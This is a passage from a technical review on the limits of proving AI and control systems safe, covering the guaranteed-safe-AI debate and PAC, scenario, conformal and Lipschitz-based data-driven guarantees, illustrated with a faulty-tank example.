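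Fetzer's article angered readers. *Editorial Process Verification*, a letter to the journal, protested that he had wrongly described the aim of verification as an absolute guarantee. Barwise's *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989) reports two replies that were more considered. Bevier, Smith and Young argued that if engineers model a computer down to its logic gates, the difference between a physical gate and its mathematical counterpart is too small to matter. They said that anyone who denied the connection between the two would have to deny that physical science is possible. Dobson and Randell held that nobody can prove that a program will execute correctly, but that a proof is a reason for believing it will, because it excludes certain kinds of error.

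Barwise, a logician, treated verification as applied mathematics. A theorem about a model applies to the world to the extent that the model fits it, and people usually have to judge the fit by experience. He used the term "Fallacy of Identification" for forgetting the difference between a model and the thing it models. He thought models of computers fit better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. He thought models of a computer's surroundings and users fit much worse, and that many failures of working programs came from situations nobody had foreseen.

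Fetzer did not reject this view, and wrote in a later online exchange that he had always accepted verification as a branch of applied mathematics. Once both sides accept that, the useful questions are how good a particular model is and what evidence supports it. In a car with a learned camera model, engineers can model the controller's code well, but the learned model stands in for the part they model worst. Barwise defended approximate models by arguing that nearly correct assumptions lead to nearly correct conclusions if the world is "continuous enough". The faulty tank violates that condition within a band 0.004 wide.

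In *Fetzer*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Ladkin (2019) refuted in a few lines the claim that verification is always impossible. If the specification is logically equivalent to "true", one step of logic proves that any program meets it, including one running on a real machine. This counterexample relies on a requirement that no system could violate. The argument from finite data has the same exception, because its fourth premise fails if the specification allows everything that a system matching the record could do.

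### Cheap proofs, computing cost and incompleteness

AI systems can now write very large proofs that a computer checks line by line. If proofs are becoming easier to produce, perhaps engineers will eventually be able to verify real control systems.

Automatic proof checking answers one old criticism of verification. De Millo, Perlis and Lipton (1979) argued that mathematicians come to trust a proof because other mathematicians read and use it, whereas nobody wants to read a long, tedious proof about a program. A proof checker can check such a proof without anyone reading it. Reducing the work that proofs require also makes it practical to verify more software, use finer abstractions, and check a network's error against known equations.

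Mathematicians can prove a theorem about whole numbers from a few axioms, without measuring whether the numbers in the proof resemble the real ones. But anything proved from the 101 recordings alone, however long the proof, must be true of both tanks, because both produced those recordings. A proof that the tank is safe therefore needs some further assumption.

Computer-checked proofs are useful partly because people have to write down such assumptions to produce them. In *AutoAssumption*, Sadalski, Guo and colleagues (2026) had AI agents restate 89 published algorithms for running language models as proofs with explicit assumptions. Some of these algorithms speed up a large model by having a small model draft text for the large one to check. The proofs established that eight such methods leave the large model's output statistically unchanged. For five of them, this had been claimed without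 proof. Sadalski and colleagues still timed each method on a graphics processor to find out how fast it runs.

Finite data therefore sets a limit that faster computing cannot remove. Verifying a network can be slow because the general problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast in every case. Better algorithms and hardware can still reduce the 1,043 hours that Akinwande and colleagues needed. The tank example requires almost no computing, but even an infinitely fast computer could not determine which tank produced the recordings.

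It is also different from the limits of logic. Some of those are well established: no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, argues for a further limit that applies to AI safety in particular. The Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) of a string of digits *x* is the length of the shortest program that prints it. Hasan encodes an AI system's input, its output and a safety policy as one string *x*, and writes *P*(*x*) if the output obeys the policy. The theorem is that for any fixed, sound system of proof, there is a size of *n* beyond which it cannot prove any statement of the form

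*P*(*x*) and *K*(*x*) > *n*.

Suppose it could prove a statement of the form *K*(*x*) > *n* for a large *n*. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found one of such a statement, and print the *x* in it. The program's length would be a fixed number of digits plus the roughly log *n* digits needed to write down *n*. For large *n* that is far fewer than *n* digits, so the program would be a description of *x* shorter than *n* digits, which contradicts *K*(*x*) > *n*.

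The theorem is correct, but it does not support Hasan's conclusion that no fixed verifier can certify all the safe cases above a given complexity. The theorem rules out proving that *x* is complex, whereas a verifier only has to prove *P*(*x*) to certify a case. Suppose a binary string obeys the policy if its last digit is 0. Half of all binary strings obey this policy, so it satisfies Hasan's assumption that safe cases are plentiful. A verifier can certify every one of them by reading a single digit, however complex the string is. If Hasan's conclusion were right, his remedy of attaching a proof to each output would also fail, because each proof must still belong to a system that the checker accepts.

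Incompleteness results concern fully described systems. The difficulty in the tank example is that the description is missing. The logic is trivial, so a more powerful one would not help, but having the correct formula would remove the difficulty.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan to rely on proofs about a model of the world is "guaranteed safe AI", described by Dalrymple and colleagues. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to include all future effects that matter to the specification, and to overestimate the possibilities where feasible, which applies the requirement of soundness to everything an AI system might affect.

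They argue that testing alone cannot provide enough assurance. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. People might drive more aggressively around such cars once they get used to them. This is a good objection to relying on test mileage, and it applies equally to a world model fitted to traffic data from before the change.

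In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), one of the main critiques, Andrew Dickson points out that nobody has a proof of this kind for any engineered system in physical use. Engineers formally verified that software for the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021, was free of certain internal faults, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. One analysis attributes only about a fifth of the failure risk of Mars missions to software. In a 2024 talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds also criticised papers in this area for claiming too much, while supporting formal verification as one method among several.

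*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, accepts that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be imprecise and still sound. For example, a model might only give an upper limit of 50 degrees for a temperature, without predicting its value. Soundness is the right standard, and it is much easier to meet than exact prediction. However, the limit must still hold in every situation the system may encounter, and a thousand readings below 50 do not establish that. It has to be established some other way, such as from the physics of the heater.

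The two sides also disagree about machines that make DNA to order. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating the virus and a human body over years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered a single very simple cell for 20 minutes. The reply proposes an easier test: check each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus in. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, just as extra arrows in an abstraction cause false alarms. The test needs far less computation, but its guarantee depends on the premise that viruses have no other way into a cell. Biologists can examine and test that premise, which is an advantage over a network that no one can read.

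Dickson also took the proposal to promise a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied in a comment that the specification can include probabilities of harm. This corrects Dickson's reading, but the problem of fit remains, because the verifier calculates those probabilities from the world model. If the model omits the second supply pipe, the verifier's low probability of overflow will be as unjustified as a proof that overflow is impossible.

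They differ most about what AI can contribute. Dickson expected AI to help much more with proving than with modelling. According to the reply, it would help with both, for example by drafting parts of a world model and finding surprising consequences for human experts to check. As evidence of progress in proving, the reply cited a benchmark on which success rates had risen from 26 to 63 per cent in a year. AI may well improve modelling too. An assistant with broad knowledge might have asked the radar's designers about the moon, or told the engineer to check whether the tank had another pipe. It could also choose more informative measurements. But if it had only the 101 recordings, it could not establish that the abstraction fits any more than the engineer could.

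The reply's other safeguard is a monitor that compares the real system with the model during use and switches to a cautious backup controller if they diverge. The reply's example is Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play in a simulation fitted to data. The simulation represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. Nobody has certified how far this differs from real rubber, but the robot beats most human players, and a monitor could detect when the springs were a poor match. An error in table tennis only loses the robot a point. With the faulty tank, the monitor would first detect a mismatch at a level of 0.9, which is already in the unsafe cell.

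One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* called it "risible" to claim that useful sound models are feasible. That is too sweeping, because the proposal's co-author limits the claim to fields with solid scientific understanding and without chaotic behaviour, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and excludes chatbots. The commenter added that a monitor would be pointless if there really were a guarantee, but the guarantee is conditional, and a monitor can detect signs that the condition has failed. Another commenter asked how anyone would build a sound model of human psychology. Verifying a self-driving car involves a smaller version of that problem, since the car's world model has to cover everything that pedestrians and other drivers might do.

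## Probabilistic guarantees from sampled behaviour

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee uses random samples to bound how often a learned model is wrong. The violation level *ε* is the tolerated chance of an error on a new sample, and the confidence 1 − *β* is the chance of drawing samples for which this bound holds. The engineer does not need the system's equations or a smoothness assumption, but the samples must be independent, and new cases must come from the same probability distribution.

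### Counting samples without an error

In the simplest case, the engineer fixes the model before she draws any samples. If its chance of error is greater than *ε*, it gets one random sample right with probability less than 1 − *ε*, and *N* independent samples right with probability less than (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. She therefore chooses *N* large enough that

(1 − *ε*)ᴺ ≤ *β*.

An engineer chooses the number of samples *N* so that a model whose error probability exceeds *ε* has at most a *β* chance of passing all *N* without an error. If her model passes them all, she can state with confidence 1 − *β* that its error probability is at most *ε*.

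| Violation level *ε* | *β* | Error-free samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | one in a million | 1,375 |
| 0.001 | one in a million | 13,809 |
| 0.001 | one in a trillion | 27,618 |
| one in a billion | one in a million | about 13.8 billion |

Raising the confidence by making *β* a million times smaller only doubles the number of samples in the table, whereas making *ε* a million times smaller multiplies that number by a million.

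The faulty tank, whose valve sticks open at levels between 0.553 and 0.557, shows that such a guarantee can hold even when the tests miss a fault. If the engineer tests her model at random levels between 0 and 1, each test has a probability of 0.004 of landing in the band. The chance that 500 tests all miss it is 0.996⁵⁰⁰, or 13.5 per cent, so about one engineer in seven would see no errors. With *β* at one in a million, 500 tests without an error support only the claim that the model is wrong at no more than 2.7 per cent of levels, which is true of the faulty tank because the band covers only 0.4 per cent of them.

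### When the same samples shape the model

The simple formula fails if the engineer fits the model to the samples she tests it on. Suppose she wants an interval that contains the next level for nearly every starting level in C. She records *N* random steps and takes the interval from the lowest next level to the highest. It contains every sample because she drew it around them, so a perfect score is no longer evidence. The chance that such an interval leaves out more than *ε* of the probability is at most

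(1 − *ε*)ᴺ + *Nε*(1 − *ε*)ᴺ⁻¹.

The second term, which accounts for fitting, raises *N* from 13,809 to about 16,700 when the violation level is 0.001 and *β* is one in a million.

The scenario approach extends this reasoning to other models. Each sample, or scenario, imposes a constraint, and an optimiser picks the best model that meets all of them. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, the problem must be convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two acceptable models is also acceptable. With *m* fitted parameters, it is then enough to have

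*N* ≥ (2/*ε*)(ln(1/*β*) + *m*).

At the same levels as before, fitting ten parameters requires about 47,600 samples, and fitting a hundred requires about 227,600. This formula does not cover neural networks, because fitting one is not a convex problem.

A more general version does not require convexity. It replaces *m* with the complexity of the solution, which is the size of the smallest subset of the samples that would have produced the same model. The engineer finds this number after fitting the model. For the interval it is two, because the lowest and highest samples determine the result. If the complexity is low, most of the samples fit a model that they did not help determine, so they are nearly as good as fresh tests.

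She can also avoid the problem by fitting the model to one set of samples and testing it on another, in which case the simple formula applies. But if the model fails the test and she changes it, she needs a new test set, because she has used the old one for fitting.

### Arrows drawn from single steps

Devonport, Saoud and Arcak (2021), in *Symbolic Abstractions From Data*, applied PAC analysis to the kind of grid abstraction used for the tank. Their method treats the system as a black box that an engineer can start in any state:

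1. Divide the states into *n* cells and choose *k* commands.
2. For each pair of a cell and a command, draw *M* random states from the cell, apply the command, and record where the system is one step later.
3. Draw an arrow from the cell to every cell that at least one sample reached.

The required number of samples for each pair is

*M* ≥ (1/*ε*)(*n* ln 2 + ln(*nk*/*β*)).

The first term in the bracket comes from fitting, because the samples determine which cells receive an arrow and there are 2ⁿ possible sets of cells. Devonport and colleagues bound the chance of being misled about any one set and add these bounds over all the sets. The second term comes from dividing the allowance *β* among the *nk* pairs so that all the guarantees hold at once. Wu and colleagues point out that an earlier method used the full *β* at each of several stages instead of dividing it, so its overall chance of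 failure could exceed *β*.

The example is a simulated ship that has to reach a dock within two minutes without hitting two obstacles. Its state has three variables, two for position and one for heading. Dividing each into 15 intervals gives a grid of 3,375 cells, and there are 64 commands. For a violation level of 0.1 and *β* of one in a million, each of the 216,000 pairs of cell and command needs 23,655 samples, about 5.1 billion in all. Building the abstraction took 18 hours, and the resulting controller covered more than 92 per cent of the states.

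Almost all the samples are needed because the method has to consider 2³³⁷⁵ sets of cells possible. Devonport and colleagues note that extra information about the system could greatly reduce the number of samples. If the engineer knew for each pair a list of 50 cells that contained every possible successor, the same calculation would give 608 samples per pair. The engineer would have to get that list from information other than the samples, such as the ship's top speed.

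### Why single steps do not multiply

A violation level of 0.1 applies to one step. Devonport and colleagues extend it to *m* steps by multiplication, so the real system follows the abstraction throughout with probability at least (1 − *ε*)ᵐ. Each step of the ship's motion lasts five seconds, so over two minutes, or 24 steps, this lower bound is 0.9²⁴, about 8 per cent. To reach 99 per cent over the whole voyage by the same formula, the engineer would need about 1.2 trillion samples.

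Even the 8 per cent figure assumes that after each step the system is equally likely to be anywhere in its new cell, as the sampled states were, and this is generally false. The faulty tank is a counterexample. The band takes up 1.6 per cent of cell C, so in the abstraction without an arrow from C to D, a random level in C follows an arrow with probability 98.4 per cent. Squaring this gives a probability of at least 96.8 per cent that two steps in a row follow arrows, so at most 3.2 per cent of runs should enter D. In fact 4.8 per cent do, because the loop steers further levels into the band.

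*Data-driven Abstractions for Verification of Deterministic Systems* (Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo, 2023) gives a more extreme example. Every trajectory from a starting cell enters one corner of a second cell, and every trajectory from that corner goes on to an unsafe cell. Most random samples from the whole second cell lead somewhere safe, so the one-step data suggest a moderate risk when the real risk is 100 per cent.

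Coppola, Peruffo and Mazo later concluded, in *Data-Driven Abstractions for Control Systems via Random Exploration* (2024), that the abstraction of Devonport and colleagues does not satisfy its own definition. That seems too strong, because the definition concerns a random state in each cell, and the samples do come from that distribution. The problem is the multiplication, which is incorrect for the real closed loop. It would be correct for an artificial system that replaced its state after every step with a new random one from the same cell.

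### Sampling whole runs

Coppola and colleagues avoid multiplication by sampling complete runs. They draw a random starting state, let the system run for *H* steps, and record only which cell it is in at each step. Runs with independent starting states are independent samples, even if the steps within each run depend strongly on one another.

To build the abstraction, they cut each recording into overlapping pieces of a fixed length. Every distinct piece becomes an abstract state. One piece can follow another if they overlap like dominoes, with the end of the first matching the beginning of the second. Runs of the ordinary tank that start in C produce recordings such as CCBBB and CBBBB. Cut into pieces of three, they give CCB, CBB and BBB, and the only possible order is

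CCB → CBB → BBB → BBB → …

Because there is no piece CCC, the engineer can prove that the level eventually leaves C, which they could not prove with the four-cell abstraction. Longer pieces make an abstraction more precise, but there are more of them to find.

The scenario approach then guarantees, with confidence 1 − *β*, that a new run from a random start has a probability of at most *ε* of producing, within *H* steps, a sequence that the abstraction cannot produce. The complexity is the smallest number of recorded runs that together contain every observed piece. For the tank it is one, because CCBBB contains all three pieces.

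Sampling runs also finds faults sooner than sampling single steps when the loop steers the system towards them. The engineer needs 3,447 random single steps to have a 99.9999 per cent chance of hitting the tank's band, but only 281 two-step runs from random levels in C to have the same chance of seeing the tank enter D.

In the doctoral thesis *Abstraction Learning with Guarantees*, Coppola (2026) reports benchmarks with *β* set to one in a trillion. The first three rows below are for a simulated linear system with two variables, divided into 81 or 6,561 regions. The last row is for a simulated agent that has learned to reach a target and avoid obstacles.

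| Benchmark | Piece length | Runs | Steps per run | Guaranteed *ε* | Rate in fresh runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 regions | 3 | 100,000 | 9 | 0.35% | 0.0006% |
| 6,561 regions | 3 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 1.9% | 0.14% |
| 6,561 regions | 9 | 1,000,000 | 9 | 6.9% | 0.52% |
| Agent and obstacles | 27 | 10,000 | 40 | 0.41% | not reported |

The guaranteed levels are well above the measured rates, by a factor of almost 600 in the first row. Part of that gap arises because the bound has to hold for any distribution and at very high confidence. The finer grid needed ten times as many runs and still gave a weaker guarantee, because there were 33,541 pieces of length three to find, compared with 454 for the coarser grid.

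Three of the 10,000 runs were enough to supply all 27 pieces of the agent's abstraction, and a model checker used the abstraction to prove that the agent reaches the target. An engineer checking only that property could have counted successes instead. With no failures in 10,000 runs, the simple formula gives 0.28 per cent, which is better than the abstraction's 0.41 per cent. The abstraction is useful when there are many properties to check, since one set of runs and one guarantee cover them all. The thesis also applies the method to charging a simulated lithium-ion battery, where an automated procedure alternates between training a charging policy and verifying it.

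### Beyond the length of the recordings

A guarantee from runs of *H* steps covers the first *H* steps of a new run. Coppola and colleagues show with a small example that this guarantee does not extend to longer runs without further assumptions. In the example, a number between 0 and 1 halves at every step until it is at or below a small threshold, and then it jumps above one half. If the threshold is 0.001 and the start is random, the jump occurs in the first step with a probability of only 0.001. An engineer who recorded only single steps could therefore correctly certify that the jump is unlikely in the first step, even though every run makes the jump within eleven steps.

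Knowledge of the dynamics can extend a guarantee to longer runs. In the 2024 paper, Coppola and colleagues guaranteed an abstraction of another linear system for four steps at a level of 1.2 per cent. Using only a known limit on how strongly the system can squeeze states together, they could extend this to five steps at 14 per cent. They also knew how quickly the system's trajectories converge, and could calculate that after five steps it stays in one region whatever command it receives. A million new runs of five steps therefore gave a guarantee for runs of any length, at 6.2 per cent. Unlike the four-step guarantee, which came from sampling alone, this one also depends on the convergence rate being correct.

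### Commands that the controller chooses

An engineer who uses the abstraction to design a controller has to sample commands as well as starting states, because the controller does not exist yet. Coppola and colleagues draw whole sequences of commands at random. But the finished controller will not choose commands at random, and it may settle on the one sequence that triggers a behaviour missing from the abstraction.

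Because a controller may favour bad command sequences, *ε* is multiplied by the number of possible sequences. Without more information, no smaller factor would be safe. If each bad starting state has exactly one bad command sequence out of 32, random commands from that state will reveal the problem only once in 32 times on average, but a controller that always chooses that sequence will meet it every time.

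The test case is the mountain car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 250 steps. Each command lasts 50 steps, so there are five choices between two commands, or 32 possible sequences. A million runs produced 1,283 distinct pieces and a violation level of 0.075 per cent for random commands. Multiplying by 32 gives 2.4 per cent for any choice of commands. If the car could choose between the two commands at every step, the factor would be 2²⁵⁰, a 76-digit number, and the guarantee would be useless.

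Coppola and colleagues also tried training first and verifying afterwards. A reinforcement-learning algorithm used 50,000 runs to learn a controller, and the other 950,000 runs tested the closed loop with that controller. The controller set every command, leaving none free, so the factor was one. The guaranteed level was 1.4 per cent, and the car reached the top about 39 steps sooner on average. They suggest this order when the goal is fixed, and an abstraction with free commands when the goals may change.

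### Latent models and averages over visited states

The abstractions so far list what can happen, but others also include learned probabilities for each outcome. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction of Markov Decision Processes*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2022) start with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. They train an encoder that maps each state of the controller's environment to one of finitely many latent states, and they learn the transition probabilities between those latent states. A model checker can then calculate the probability of reaching a goal safely in the latent model.

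To relate that probability to the real environment, they use a bisimulation bound, which limits how differently two systems can behave from matching states. Let *L* be the average difference between the real and latent transition probabilities, taken over the states the controller visits in the long run. Goals reached later count for less, by a discount factor *γ* per step. Let *D* be the average difference between the real and latent probabilities of reaching the goal, discounted in this way. At each step the two systems may separate, which contributes at most *L* on average, or they may stay together and carry the difference at the next state. In the long run the visited states have the same distribution at every step, so the average difference at the next state is again *D*. Therefore

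*D* ≤ *γ*(*L* + *D*), and so *D* ≤ *γL*/(1 − *γ*).

With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound is 99 times *L*, the average transition error. An error of 0.001 therefore limits the difference to about 0.1, but an error of 0.01 limits it only to 0.99, which is useless for probabilities because they can't differ by more than 1. The engineer can estimate *L* from recorded transitions without knowing the equations, but estimating it to within 0.001 with *β* at one in a million takes about 6.9 million independent samples by Hoeffding's inequality.

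The bound is on an average over visited states, so a large error in a rarely visited state can barely change it. If the controller spends one step in 10,000 near a cliff edge and the latent model is completely wrong there, *L* rises by only 0.0001. The average is also specific to one controller. If the engineer uses the latent model to find a better one, the new controller will visit other states, and she has to estimate *L* again.

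### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses past errors to set a margin for the next one. For the braking car, an engineer could make 999 test runs and record the largest error in the estimated distance during each. If the largest of these recorded errors is 1.8 metres, she can predict that the error will stay within 1.8 metres throughout the next run, and the prediction will be right with a probability of at least 99.9 per cent. A verifier could then allow for any error up to 1.8 metres in its proof.

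If the new run is of the same kind as the old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has at most one chance in 1,000 of being the single worst. In general, with *n* scores and a tolerated error rate *α*, the margin is the score whose rank, counting from the lowest, is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*) rounded up to a whole number.

This argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the scores is equally likely. Scores from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable, but scores from consecutive frames of one drive are not, because an error in one frame makes a similar error in the next more likely. Scores from runs recorded in summer and a new run in winter are not exchangeable either.

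The 99.9 per cent is also an average, known as marginal coverage, taken over the new run and all the sets of 999 runs the engineer might have made. She makes only one set and then uses its margin for years. The chance that this margin covers less than 99.9 per cent of future runs can be as high as 0.999⁹⁹⁹, or about 37 per cent.

For a safety case, she needs calibration-conditional coverage, which applies to the particular margin she has computed. To be 99.9999 per cent confident that the worst recorded score covers at least 99.9 per cent of future runs, she needs 0.999ᴺ to be at most one in a million. This is the same formula as for error-free samples, so she again needs at least 13,809 recorded runs. Coppola's thesis compares conformal prediction with the scenario approach and concludes that one recent extension of conformal prediction is unsuitable for verifying the safety of dynamical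 systems.

Another problem arises if the engineer changes the controller because of the margin. Suppose the 1.8 metres are smaller than she expected and she lets the car brake later. The car then gets closer to obstacles at higher speed, so its pictures differ from those in the 999 runs. The old and new scores are no longer exchangeable, and she has to record new runs with the new controller.

### What the percentage refers to

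In all of these guarantees, *ε* is a probability over new draws from the sampling distribution. If the engineer sampled starting speeds and distances uniformly, *ε* is a share of that range of speeds and distances. It is not the chance of a crash per hour of driving, which depends on how often drivers get into each situation. It also does not limit the risk from any particular start, so a car with a violation level of 0.001 may fail every time from one combination of speed and distance.

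Small error probabilities at each step also add up over a run. The braking loop takes 1,000 steps in 50 seconds. If the model errs with a probability of up to 0.001 at each step, the sum over the run is 1, which guarantees nothing. Even if the errors were independent, the chance of a run without any could be as low as 37 per cent. To keep the total at 0.001, the engineer would need an error probability of at most one in a million per step, and therefore 13.8 million error-free samples. Recording 13,809 complete runs of 1,000 steps also takes about 13.8 million steps, and is the better choice because the samples then come from states that the closed loop visits.

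Collecting independent samples on real hardware can take a long time. The 13,809 runs of the braking test, at up to 11.9 seconds each, could take 46 hours of driving, plus the time to return the car to a new random start after every run. For a level of one in a billion, the driving alone could take more than 5,000 years. The ship's 5.1 billion five-second steps would take about 800 years at sea. The engineer can't save time by cutting one long voyage into many samples, because the pieces are not independent. Devonport et al. and Coppola et al. ran their examples in simulation, where sampling is fast, but the resulting guarantees apply to the simulator.

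Researchers who use these methods accept most of this. Coppola and colleagues say that a method that uses no knowledge of the dynamics can be expected to need many samples. But the bound holds however nonlinear the system is, and it doesn't rely on a smoothness constant that might be wrong. A random start is also a reasonable description of how a product is used if it starts from varied conditions and runs for a short time.

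Wu and colleagues use a different method, which needs no Lipschitz constant but gives a weaker guarantee. They look for a function that is non-negative on the safe states, negative elsewhere, and shrinks by no more than a fixed factor in any sampled step. Such a function can't turn negative in a sampled step that starts from a safe state, so the system stays in the safe set during that step. If the search succeeds, they can state with a chosen confidence that, from all but a small share of the safe states, the system will remain safe at the next step with high probability. For the share of exceptional states and the chance of leaving the safe set from the others to both be at most 1 per cent, the combined error in the samples must be below 0.01 per cent. With ten fitted parameters and *β* at one in a million, the scenario formula then gives a requirement of about 476,000 samples.

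They argue that this certificate remains valid as the distribution of states changes. The share of exceptional states is a property of the safe set, like a proportion of its volume, and stays the same wherever the system goes. An engineer can therefore apply the certificate again at each step while the system runs. They acknowledge that this does not make every trajectory safe.

The share of exceptional states stays the same, but it does not limit how often the system visits them. In the faulty tank, only 0.5 per cent of the safe levels lead directly to D, so a certificate that allows exceptions for 1 per cent of them would be true. Yet if the operators always filled the tank to between 0.706 and 0.714, every run would enter D at the second step. Applying the certificate again after the first step would not help, because it does not identify the exceptional levels.

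## Guarantees that rest on assumptions about the dynamics

To prove that a property holds in every state, without the exceptions a PAC guarantee allows, an engineer must assume something about how the system behaves between her samples, such as a limit on how steep its response can be.

### A known Lipschitz constant

A Lipschitz constant *L* limits how fast the next state can change as the current state changes. If *f*(*x*) is the state that follows *x*, then for any two states *x* and *y*

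|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*y*)| ≤ *L* |*x* − *y*|.

This is why the tank's 101 recordings rule out a jump from C into D for any *L* below 35. Every level is within 0.005 of a recorded one, so its next level is within 0.005*L* of a recorded next level. The highest next level recorded from C, including its upper boundary, is 0.575, which is 0.175 below D. When *L* is below 35, 0.005*L* is less than 0.175.

Samari and colleagues give the general rule. The engineer checks a condition at every sampled state and records the smallest margin by which it holds. The condition holds at every state if that margin is at least *L* times the greatest distance from any state to its nearest sample, where *L* is an upper bound on how fast the margin changes from state to state. For a system without random disturbances, this guarantee has no violation level or confidence level. If the engineer samples at random instead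 of on a grid, the samples may leave large gaps, so the guarantee holds only with a stated confidence, but it still has no violation level.

With a smaller constant, the engineer can prove the tank safe from fewer recordings. If she knows that *L* is 0.5, she needs only two, one from the middle of B and one from the middle of C. The level 0.625 leads to 0.5125. Every other level in C is within 0.125 of 0.625, so it leads to a level within 0.0625 of 0.5125, which is between 0.45 and 0.575. Similarly, the recording from 0.375 shows that all of B leads to levels between 0.325 and 0.45. These are the same ranges that the formula gave.

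The number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables, as does the number of cells in a grid abstraction. With 100 points per variable, six variables require a trillion samples. Recording them at the braking loop's rate of 20 steps a second would take about 1,600 years. A cautiously large *L* requires even more samples, because doubling *L* halves the permitted spacing, which multiplies the number of samples by 64 when there are six variables. Samari and colleagues conclude that such methods are suited mainly to simulators.

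Instead of cells, an engineer can use a barrier certificate, a function that is low where the system starts and high where it is unsafe. In *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates*, Salamati, Lavaei and colleagues (2021) look for a polynomial that is at most 1 at every starting state, at least *λ* at every unsafe state, and rises by no more than *c* per step on average. The probability of reaching an unsafe state within *H* steps is then at most (1 + *cH*)/*λ*. With *λ* = 1,000, *c* = 0.01 and *H* = 100, this bound is 0.2 per cent. They check the conditions at randomly chosen states and estimate the average rise by repeating the step from each one. But the conditions must also hold between the sampled states, and Samari and colleagues point out that random sampling does not avoid the exponential growth.

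### Where the constant comes from

Recordings alone are not enough to determine *L*. Any two of them give a slope, the difference between the next states divided by the difference between the current ones. *L* must be at least as large as the steepest of these slopes, so the data give a lower bound on *L*, but the proof needs an upper bound.

Kazemi, Majumdar and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Driven Abstraction-Based Control Synthesis*, estimate the upper bound with extreme-value theory, the statistics of largest observations. For each command, they follow three steps:

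1. Draw random pairs of nearby starting conditions, run the system from both and calculate the slope.
2. Keep only the steepest slope from each batch of pairs.
3. Fit a curve to the distribution of these maxima, and take the value at which the curve ends as the estimate of *L*.

The choice of curve relies on a theorem that if the rescaled maxima of larger and larger batches converge to a fixed distribution, that distribution belongs to one of three families. Kazemi and colleagues choose the reverse Weibull family because it is the only one with an upper bound, and the slopes of a Lipschitz system are bounded. But boundedness does not guarantee a reverse Weibull distribution, since the maxima of some bounded quantities follow the Gumbel, another of the three families. The estimate also assumes that the batches are large enough and include some of the steepest places. If every pair misses the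 edges of the faulty tank's narrow band, the slopes and the estimate are all 0.5.

Kazemi and colleagues say that their estimate of *L* reaches the true value only as the number of samples goes to infinity, so an abstraction built directly from it has no formal guarantee. Instead, for each cell and command, they fit a limit on how far apart trajectories can spread, and use the estimate to tighten the fit by a safety margin proportional to *L*. If the estimate is too low, the margin is too small. The 99 per cent confidence in their examples accounts for misleading samples in the fit but not for a wrong value of *L*.

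Even so, the margin made a difference when they compared three ways of designing a controller for a simulated three-generator power grid. A method that used the grid's equations found 252,976 cells from which a controller could keep the frequency within limits. Their own method found 230,760, all of them among those cells. A PAC method without the margin found 246,424, but 1,079 of these were not among the cells found with the equations. In one of those 1,079, the chosen command was supposed to be safe under any disturbance, but the largest disturbance drove the power grid out of the region the controller could handle. Their own method took about 88 hours with a fixed grid of cells, but starting with large cells and subdividing them cut this to 50 minutes.

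*DARSY* (Badings, Gracia and colleagues, 2026) presents a software tool for building abstractions from data and lists other sources for the constant, including expert knowledge and worst-case reasoning about a model with unknown parameters. To apply worst-case reasoning to the braking car, suppose the engineer does not know how strong the brakes are but knows that the deceleration depends only on the braking command. Two cars that receive the same command and differ in speed by 1 metre per second will still differ by 1 metre per second after the step, and the distance between them will have changed by 0.05 metres. The engineer can therefore derive the limits without measuring the brakes. The limits would be wrong if the tyres lost their grip above a certain speed, because the deceleration would then jump.

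### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process replaces the single constant with a more detailed assumption about smoothness. It fits a curve *m*(*x*) to the recordings and gives each point a width *σ*(*x*), which is zero at a recording without noise and grows away from it. The engineer chooses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the values at two points are related. The kernel also assigns each function a norm, a number that is larger for functions that vary more. If the true function has a norm of at most *B* and the recordings contain no noise, then at every point

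|*f*(*x*) − *m*(*x*)| ≤ *B* *σ*(*x*).

When the recordings are noisy, the bound is wider and holds at a stated confidence level. Reed and colleagues' latent-space abstraction relies on such a bound.

The norm raises the same difficulty as *L*. The engineer can calculate the smallest norm of any function that passes through all the recordings. If that norm is above *B*, the assumption is false, but a value below *B* does not confirm the assumption, because the true function's norm may still exceed *B*.

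The choice of kernel can also be wrong. Every function with a finite norm under the popular squared-exponential kernel is smooth, so if the response has a sharp corner, as when a valve reaches its stop, the bound is invalid for any *B*. Strictly, this kernel excludes even a straight line such as the tank's formula, so the engineer would have to add a linear term. Kernels also have adjustable settings, and Nazeri, Mathiesen and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, call obtaining valid bounds a significant challenge when the right settings are unknown.

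### Systems that preserve order

A system is monotone if its next states keep the order of its current states. In a monotone tank, a higher level now never leads to a lower level next. The next level from anywhere in a cell therefore lies between the levels recorded after the cell's two ends. The levels 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 lead to 0.325, 0.45 and 0.575, so these three recordings prove a monotone tank safe without any constant.

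However many variables there are, the engineer needs recordings at only two corners of each cell, the one where every variable is lowest and the one where every variable is highest. The number of cells still grows exponentially with the number of variables. Samari and colleagues list biological systems, chemical reactions and transport networks among the places where monotone systems occur.

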